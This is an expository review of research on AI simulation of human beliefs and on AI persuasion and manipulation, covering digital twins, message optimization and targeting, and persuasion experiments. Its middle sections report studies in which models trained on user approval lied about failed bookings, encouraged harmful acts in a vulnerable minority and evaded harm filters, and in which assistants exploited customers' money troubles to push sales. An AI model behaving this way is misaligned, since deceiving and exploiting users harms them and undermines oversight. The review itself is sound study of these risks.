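*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw what others thought and could then change their rating. In the repeat, 12 open models received the demographic details and personality scores of 341 participants. The models changed their answers more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed others' opinions more closely. Among the six models that answer without reasoning first, the correlation between the gap to others' opinions and the change in belief averaged 0.47, compared with about 0.32 for the real participants. A simulation built on such models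 would tend to exaggerate how quickly opinions spread.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the opposite error, underestimating an effect. Shao and colleagues had it simulate two experiments that told people how widely others support action on climate change. One had 4,003 American participants and used the message that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Sonnet's predictions matched the human results on three of four measures of what people intended to do, but predicting no effect every time would have matched all four. On an index of what people believe others think, real participants moved by 0.351 SD and simulated ones by only 0.065. Shao and colleagues singled out this index after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. Still, the real shift was more than five times the simulated one, and halving Sonnet's predictions to correct for GPT-4's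 exaggeration would have widened the gap.

### Predicting one person

Average effects are easier to predict than one person's response, because errors about different people partly cancel out in the average. Predicting one person's response is the task of a digital twin, a language model prompted or trained to answer as that person would.

The best-known twins came from Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% of them scores 85%. This adjustment is sensible because a twin shouldn't be expected to match a person's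 answers better than the person does.

Accuracy is also easy to misread, because a model can correctly answer questions on which nearly everyone agrees without knowing anything about the individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains why the high correlations that Park and colleagues report are not comparable with its own. Park's team computed the correlation across questions for each person. A twin that gave the national average answer to every question could do well on this measure, because people broadly agree that some statements are more plausible than others. Peng and colleagues computed it across people for each question, which shows whether the twins can tell one person from another. The paper also objects that Park's data are not public, so nobody outside the team can check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

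They built their twins from more than 500 answers per person, covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and much else. In an earlier test, twins built from the same data had reached a relative accuracy of 88%. Peng and colleagues then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a piece of misinformation or apply for a particular job. They compared the twins with simpler alternatives:

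| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the full scale. By that measure, adding a person's answers to hours of questions made the twin barely more accurate than using 14 demographic facts alone. The added answers did improve the correlation, but it was still low at 0.197, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

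The twins' average answers were not much better. They differed from the human averages by 0.352 SD on a typical question, so the whole simulated panel was about as informative as a survey of ten real people. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions: the twins differed too little from one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological biases and behaved more rationally than people do.

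Newer models still have this problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) compares a January 2026 survey of Americans with digital twins running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model came within an average of 5 percentage points of the survey results on some questions, but these were partly different questions for each model. Without the real survey, a user would have had little way of knowing which model to trust on which question. Even so, Simile, a startup based on Park's work, has raised $100 million from investors.

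Predicting reactions to particular posts is closer to what an advertiser or propagandist would want. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, gave 27 language models descriptions of 1,511 Serbians and asked how each person had reacted to 56 social media posts. When the models had to choose between "like" and "dislike", they scored 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect and any strategy that ignores the input scores 0. A conventional text classifier trained on people's reactions scored 0.36. Bojić and colleagues conclude that the language models are not accurate enough to target individuals precisely, but note that the models need no training for the task, so they are easy to use in a new country or campaign. A platform that already holds millions of its users' reactions may do better with a trained classifier.

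These tests mostly compare a twin's answer with the person's answer in the same situation, which doesn't show whether the twin can predict what a message changes. Suppose a twin correctly predicts that a woman will support the sugar tax after she reads about heart disease. She may have supported it all along, and even a twin that matched every answer she ever gave could be wrong about how she would have answered without reading about heart disease. Proma and colleagues came closer to testing a message's effect by comparing how far each person and each simulated counterpart moved after seeing other people's opinions, and found only a weak correlation. Even those shifts don't quite measure the effect of seeing the opinions, because people often give a different answer the second time without any new message.

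## How does an accurate model become a plan for influencing people?

Someone who can predict how each available message would affect its readers can influence them simply by searching those predictions for the message that best serves their goal and sending it. The search helps even when the predictions are fairly poor, though much less than the planner is likely to expect. It works for both honest and dishonest goals. Some systems get the same result without predicting anything.

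### The best of ten messages

Suppose a campaign has ten draft messages and a model that predicts how many percentage points each would add to support for a policy. The true effects have a standard deviation of s points, and the predictions have a correlation of r with them. If the effects and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), sending the message with the highest prediction beats sending one at random by an average of

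gain = 1.54 × s × r.

The 1.54 is the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If s is one percentage point, a correlation of 0.45 gives a gain of 0.7 points and a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.4. With 10 million readers, 0.7 points is about 70,000 people.

These figures are illustrative, but the lower correlation is realistic. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted how far people's beliefs moved during a conversation with a chatbot, and the best models reached correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. The comparison is rough because the study compared conversations rather than rival messages.

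The planner will probably expect much more than 0.7 points. If each prediction is the true effect plus a random error, the predictions vary more than the effects do, with a standard deviation of s / r. For a correlation of 0.45 that is 2.2 points, so the highest of ten predictions will average 1.54 × 2.2 = 3.4 points above the mean. The same calculation for longer lists of messages gives these gains, in percentage points:

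| Messages compared | Expected gain, r = 0.45 | Real gain, r = 0.45 | Expected gain, r = 0.9 | Real gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A planner with the weaker model has to compare hundreds of messages to match what the stronger model achieves with ten.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this disappointment and showed that even when no estimate is biased, the chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. In the extreme case, where every option is worthless, the best-looking of three will seem to be worth 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of 30 about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer.

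The remedy is to shrink every prediction towards the average. In the example the right factor is r², which reduces the expected 3.4 points to 0.7. Shrinking all the predictions equally doesn't change which message comes first, so a planner who doesn't correct for the curse still sends the same message and is wrong only about its effect. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore separates the overestimate from the regret, which is the amount lost by not choosing the truly best option. In the example the planner expects 3.42 points and gets 0.69, an overestimate of 2.73. The best message would have gained 1.54 points, so the regret is 0.85.

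When some predictions are noisier than others, shrinking them toward the average effect can change which message looks best. Suppose a well-tested message has a predicted effect of 2 points with a typical error of 0.5, and an untested one has a predicted effect of 3 points with a typical error of 2. If true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, shrinking lowers the estimates to 1.6 points for the tested message and 0.6 for the untested one.

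Real searches can do worse than the formula predicts. In the Diplomacy experiment, comparing more options raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain. The formula assumes that huge errors are as rare as huge effects. If a model occasionally makes huge errors about one kind of message, a longer search mostly finds more of those errors.

Companies already run searches like this on simulated people. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies for industry partners, several of which compared messages, prices or contract terms. In one, simulated clients with detailed profiles were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a contract with revised payment and liability terms than one with revised liability terms alone. Without the profiles, they were 15.5 points less likely to accept it, although the prompts also differed in other ways.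 Zhu and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test on real people, not as validated predictions.

### When does targeting help?

Targeting means sending different messages to different people. Suppose that half the population is young and half is old, and that two messages shift support by these numbers of percentage points:

| Plan | Effect on the young | Effect on the old | Average |
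|---|---|---|---|
| Message A to everyone | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Message B to everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A to the young, B to the old | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Targeting adds 1.5 points here. It would add nothing if everyone responded alike, or if the two groups responded differently but the same message worked best for both. That would happen if A moved the young by 4 points and the old by 3, while B moved the young by 1 and the old by 0.

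The planner must also know which message to send to each person. If a share p of people in each group receive the right message, the average effect is 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p), because the wrong message moves the young by 1 point and the old by 0. With 60% of people matched correctly, the average is 2.3 points, barely better than sending everyone the same message. With fewer than half matched correctly, targeting is worse than sending everyone the same message. Targeting therefore depends on predicting how a message's effect varies from person to person, which GPT-4 did much less reliably than it predicted average effects.

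Choosing whom to contact is an easier problem. A campaign that can send message A to only half the population will move its readers by 4 points if it writes to the young, and by 2 if it picks people at random. It needs only one message and a rough idea of who responds most. A fraudster looking for the few people likely to pay is solving the same problem.

### One method, opposite goals

These calculations don't depend on whether the people who change their minds are better off. This is a practical consequence of the earlier point that a causal model learned for one objective can be used for any other objective defined over the same variables.

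Helping smokers quit is a benign example. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or meant to start within a month. Each had rated ten of 124 messages for their content and for how much they would help with cravings or with quitting. A digital twin, which was a language model given a smoker's profile and seven of the ratings, predicted the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for conventional models given only the smoker's characteristics and at most 39% for language models without the smoker's past ratings.

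The predictions were accurate enough to be useful. When Han and colleagues picked the 5 to 25 messages with the highest predicted ratings, smokers had rated those messages higher than a random selection, and less than half a point below the best possible selection. A health service could use the same method to send each smoker the messages most likely to help. A tobacco company that had to fund an anti-smoking campaign could use it to choose the messages with the lowest predicted ratings. Both would be relying on ratings, though, and a smoker can rate a message highly without quitting.

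Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people ask a GPT-4o chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions they gave the chatbot a hidden goal, either harmful or prosocial. If a user felt lonely, a chatbot with the harmful goal of making people dependent on it might offer to be the one place the user could turn, while one with the prosocial goal might offer support that left the user more independent. In the personalised versions, the chatbot could use the same facts about the user for either purpose.

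An honest campaign has fewer messages to choose from than a fraudster, who can also use lies and threats. If those extra messages work as well on average as the honest ones, having 100 messages instead of ten raises the gain from picking the best one by about 60%. But an honest campaign can ask people for help. The smokers wanted to quit and told researchers what they thought of each message, which few people would do for a fraudster.

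A planner who chooses messages only by their predicted effects will pick a manipulative one whenever it is predicted to work best, even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The same can happen without any prediction.

### Trial and error on real users

A company with enough users can show them different versions of a message at random, record what they do and keep the version that works best. Randomising rules out confounding, so the company learns what a message does without needing to know why. Reliably detecting the difference between a 10% and an 11% response rate takes about 15,000 people per version, which a large platform has but a campaign with a small mailing list does not.

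The optimiser's curse applies here too, though the error comes from luck in the sample rather than from prediction. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction developed at Meta because the experiments that companies select for launch tend to have exaggerated results. The method shrinks each estimate by an amount suited to that experiment. Berman and colleagues found that no correction is best for every purpose, but that someone who only wants to pick the winner can usually rely on the uncorrected averages. A company can therefore find more effective messages by trial and error even if its staff badly misjudge how effective those messages are.

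It can improve only what the company measures soon enough, such as clicks, purchases or minutes watched. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could produce manipulation in recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social network or video site shows each user. A recommender rewarded for viewing time might steer users into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have started. Platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, which suggests that their recommenders had learned to promote them, although Carroll and colleagues note other possible causes for the spread of such posts.

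Some platforms were considering optimising for long-term engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that this could make things worse. Nobody becomes addicted because of one recommendation, but a system that optimises over months has many chances to change what a user wants.

### Training on approval

Developers can also build trial and error into a model's training. In the best-known demonstration, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely, and the cycle repeated.

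Within a few cycles, the model did whatever earned approval. When a flight booking failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

In another version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward this kind of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. As in the targeting example, this pleases more users than treating everyone the same. In the simplest case, sensible advice for everyone pleases 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all.

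Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) mostly failed to reveal the problem.

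The researchers wrote the simulated users, so the experiment shows what a model will learn if some people reward manipulation, but not how many real people do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three sets of real human judgments about chatbot replies. In the set with the strongest preference for agreement, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did in 35.5% of comparisons, less in 24.9%, and equally in the rest. People often favoured agreement most when the user was right.

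When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, favored the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values favored the less agreeable reply by 2 points. These results count against the idea that human approval generally teaches models to flatter. They don't rule out the pattern that Williams and colleagues found, because a vulnerable 2% of users would barely affect an average.

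Training a model to win sales or votes instead of approval can also make it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, then trained them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. Measures of deception, populism and other unwanted behaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates were low. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's posts became more accurate.

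Real people preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so its success with a simulated audience carried over to humans. Misrepresentation in its pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, about one extra pitch in 300, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than deception.

Practising on more realistic simulated audiences may make a model more persuasive. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to argue the prosecution's case in historical London trials. Some models practised only on simulated judges who weighed evidence by the rules of probability. Others also practised on simulated judges with common human biases, such as clinging to a first impression. The second group shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than the first. The test audiences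 were also language models, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold with people.

Many current models exploit vulnerable people without being specially trained to do so. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as customer-service assistants and told each to promote an option it would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When the assistant had no sales goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

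Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies, which suggests that developers can prevent this behaviour. Jiang and colleagues studied only what the assistants wrote, not whether customers would have given in.

### Does manipulation require intent?

The instruction to promote the voucher didn't mention the customer's finances, and Williams and colleagues never told their model to look for gullible users. Whether these cases count as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation has to be intentional. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. *Strengthening the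 EU AI Act* (2023) applies it to the law's phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques" to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in the definition of manipulation and leaving it out. If the definition includes intent, researchers have to measure it, and they have not agreed on how. If it doesn't, a system that tries out replies at random would count as manipulative if it happened to do something covert and harmful.

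A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of its intent. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, so anyone searching the reasoning for malice would usually have found none. The reasoning may also have had little to do with what produced the reply.

It is more informative to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Jiang and colleagues did this by altering one sentence of the customer's message, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to a statement that money was not an issue. They then counted how often a reply used the customer's situation as leverage, with and without a sales goal:

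targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

V is the rate for customers who disclosed a vulnerability, and C is the rate for those who said the opposite. The 1 and 0 stand for assistants with and without a sales goal. Random lapses cancel out on average. Across nine open models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. It was −3.4 points for customers who admitted knowing little about the subject, so the models did not exploit every weakness. The measure can show that the exploitation was not random, but not whether an assistant planned it.

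*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user cannot see. The airline's assistant clearly fits this definition. The therapy chatbot is harder to classify, because its objective was the user's approval.

A system's lack of humanlike intent does not excuse the people behind it. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, if they want a result and are reckless about how they get it. An airline that tells its assistant to sell vouchers and never checks how the assistant sells them would fit that description.

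## How strongly do AI systems change minds, and does knowing the person help?

A typed conversation of about ten minutes with a leading AI system moves people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than elite debaters do. Such conversations can also get people to sign petitions and donate money. Most of the change in opinion is gone within a year. Telling the system a few facts about the person adds only about half a point, though a detailed profile might add more.

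### Which improvements matter most?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The models argued for 707 positions, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is these participants' average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

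The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what raised the effect:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 drafts, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
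| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (a projection) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 drafts, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, yet the gap between them is larger than the 3.2 points the study projects from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Training after the initial stage therefore seems to matter more than model size.

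Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This applied the search described in the previous section to real people. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference.

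### Facts, true and false

Each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, moral reframing (presenting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

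The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. This combination would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

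The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of ones it can state accurately.

Telling a chatbot to use facts can make one model more persuasive and another less. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two issues, the US minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. The instruction to use facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 more often urged people to act, for example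 by calling their state representative, and conversations with more of these appeals produced larger shifts. This is only a correlation, since a chatbot may suggest action to people who are already changing their minds.

When results were averaged over both instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four newest models on both issues, and Grok 4 was the least. In the earlier of the two experiments, chatbots raised support on the immigration question by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the median conversation lasted seven turns, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time.

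### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a much better chance. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a £1,000 prize. They also recruited professional canvassers, and lay people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Participants chatted with one of these people or with an AI system, without being told which.

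| Persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, and their results improved by one point, which could be due to chance. In the experiments with debaters and lay people, none of the 318 estimates of individual human performances reached the AI average.

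The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Because the restriction also reduced length and speed, this result doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference. In a separate analysis, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

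The test favored the AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, and everyone was talking to a stranger. People speak much faster than they type, so the gap might be smaller face to face.

### Signatures and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing took more effort than changing an answer on a rating scale, because people had to go to another website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

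The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects may still be moderately related. Better evidence that they differ is that instructing the chatbot to use facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

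Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who had. The chatbot was prompting these supporters to act on a view they already held, which is a different task from changing their minds.

The results for donations were similar. In the contest with human experts, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence over a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. These sums are small, and larger or repeated donations may be much harder to get.

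### How long does it last?

A month after the first levers experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked the participants in their opinion experiments to rate the same statements again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people who had taken part in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, and detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated.

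About 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left almost nothing. Most of the loss therefore probably comes early, and a small remainder lasts. This is only a rough inference, because the two follow-ups used different models and topics. Some effects fade less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months.

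The fading of a persuasive effect matters less to someone who needs people to act only once, and soon. A petition signature still counts after the effect fades, and a campaign can hold its conversations in the week before a vote. These experiments did not test whether further conversations would restore the effect or add to it.

### How much of this is manipulation?

These experiments mostly measure total influence, whether it comes from sound arguments or tricks, so a large effect is not by itself evidence of manipulation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to stay truthful while trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a larger share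 of the scale than in most of the political experiments. Some of the fall may be chance, because the researchers selected people who agreed at first and had no comparison group that skipped the conversation.

Some participants also received a warning beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in participants' views by 28% and made them argue back more. The chatbot had been telling them what most economists believe, so the warning made them resist correction rather than manipulation.

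Dense factual argument is harder to classify because it looks like rational persuasion but can contain many false claims. Around seven of the roughly 22 claims made by the most persuasive combination in the levers study would be inaccurate, and people are poor at noticing. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Such an argument misrepresents the evidence to someone who cannot check it in time, so it can do the same damage to their reasoning as deliberate manipulation.

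Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation directly, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in each conversation, such as moving the person towards a riskier investment fund. In the "explicit steering" condition, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side, so the experiment measures the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

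Participants first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Afterwards the researchers recorded whether the opinion had become stronger or switched sides, and whether people would act on it, such as by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement.

| Subject | Opinions, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards | Difference made by explicit steering |
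|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | AI strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people invested their bonus | Strengthened more opinions, with no clear difference in reversals or investing |
| Public policy | AI strengthened and reversed more opinions | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no clear effect on donations | No clear difference |
| Health | Explicit steering reversed more opinions; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | No clear effect | Reversed more opinions |

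The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This may be partly because participants found the health conversations repetitive and less informative, perhaps due to the model's built-in caution about medical topics. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a safety test on British or American volunteers may be a poor guide to the effect elsewhere.

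In the policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it. This more than threefold increase made no clear difference to what people believed or did.

The total number of techniques may predict little because some of them backfire. People moved towards the model's position less often when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. But the model might also have turned to guilt because the person was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so any single one could be due to chance.

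A developer who only counts cues therefore won't learn how much influence a model has, although even a failed attempt is a process harm. The 8.8% shows that a model can adopt such techniques when given only a goal.

### Six facts about a person

Experiments on personalisation come closest to testing whether a model of the individual makes a persuader more effective. The best-known positive result is from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people each debated a political or social question against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

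The researchers measured the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate. The baseline was debates between two people who weren't given the six facts about their opponent. GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds by 81%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 161%. GPT-4 without them raised the odds by 22%, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's odds were about 48% higher with the facts than without them (1.81 / 1.22 = 1.48). Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

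Larger experiments have found much smaller gains from personalisation. In the levers study, it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) and Argyle and colleagues (2025) had also found little or no gain from tailoring political messages. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe a similar result from research on voters by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Personalising looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments, but a fourth compared it with a chatbot that didn't personalise and found no significant difference.

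Sample size probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without facts about the person was barely significant (p = 0.04). A study that small would miss an effect like the one in the levers study. When it does find a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because of the same selection problem that makes the best-looking message perform worse than expected.

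Salvi and colleagues also used a different format, limiting GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each of three stages, so choosing the right argument mattered. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation can try many arguments, and some will probably suit the person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive. If so, a persuader with room for many arguments can partly make up for not knowing the person.

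A chatbot in the "no personalisation" comparison group has no profile of the person, but it can still use what they type. Once a café owner has written that a higher minimum wage would force her to cut staff, telling the chatbot her age and education adds little. In a long conversation, the chatbot's replies are therefore still personalised, based on the conversation alone.

How a system uses personal information also matters. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about an invented city deciding on a budget for risks in a flood-barrier project. An assistant then argued against the experts' advice, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For some people, it openly explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies. The assistant was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and no personal references. Adding either personal references or praise and emojis alone made it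 less persuasive. An analogy from someone's hobby changes how an argument sounds without giving that person a better argument.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude from the small effect they found that people respond to political arguments in fairly similar ways. If so, even a perfect profile of a person would do little to make an argument more persuasive.

### Would a detailed profile do more?

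Age and party may be the wrong things to know about a person. Yazan and colleagues report that Teeny and Matz argue tailoring a message to a trait should not help unless the trait matters to the person, and that personality or moral values would work better than demographics. Some evidence supports this. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles, and people found them more persuasive than untailored ones. Some also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. But these were single messages, which again leave little room to try several arguments.

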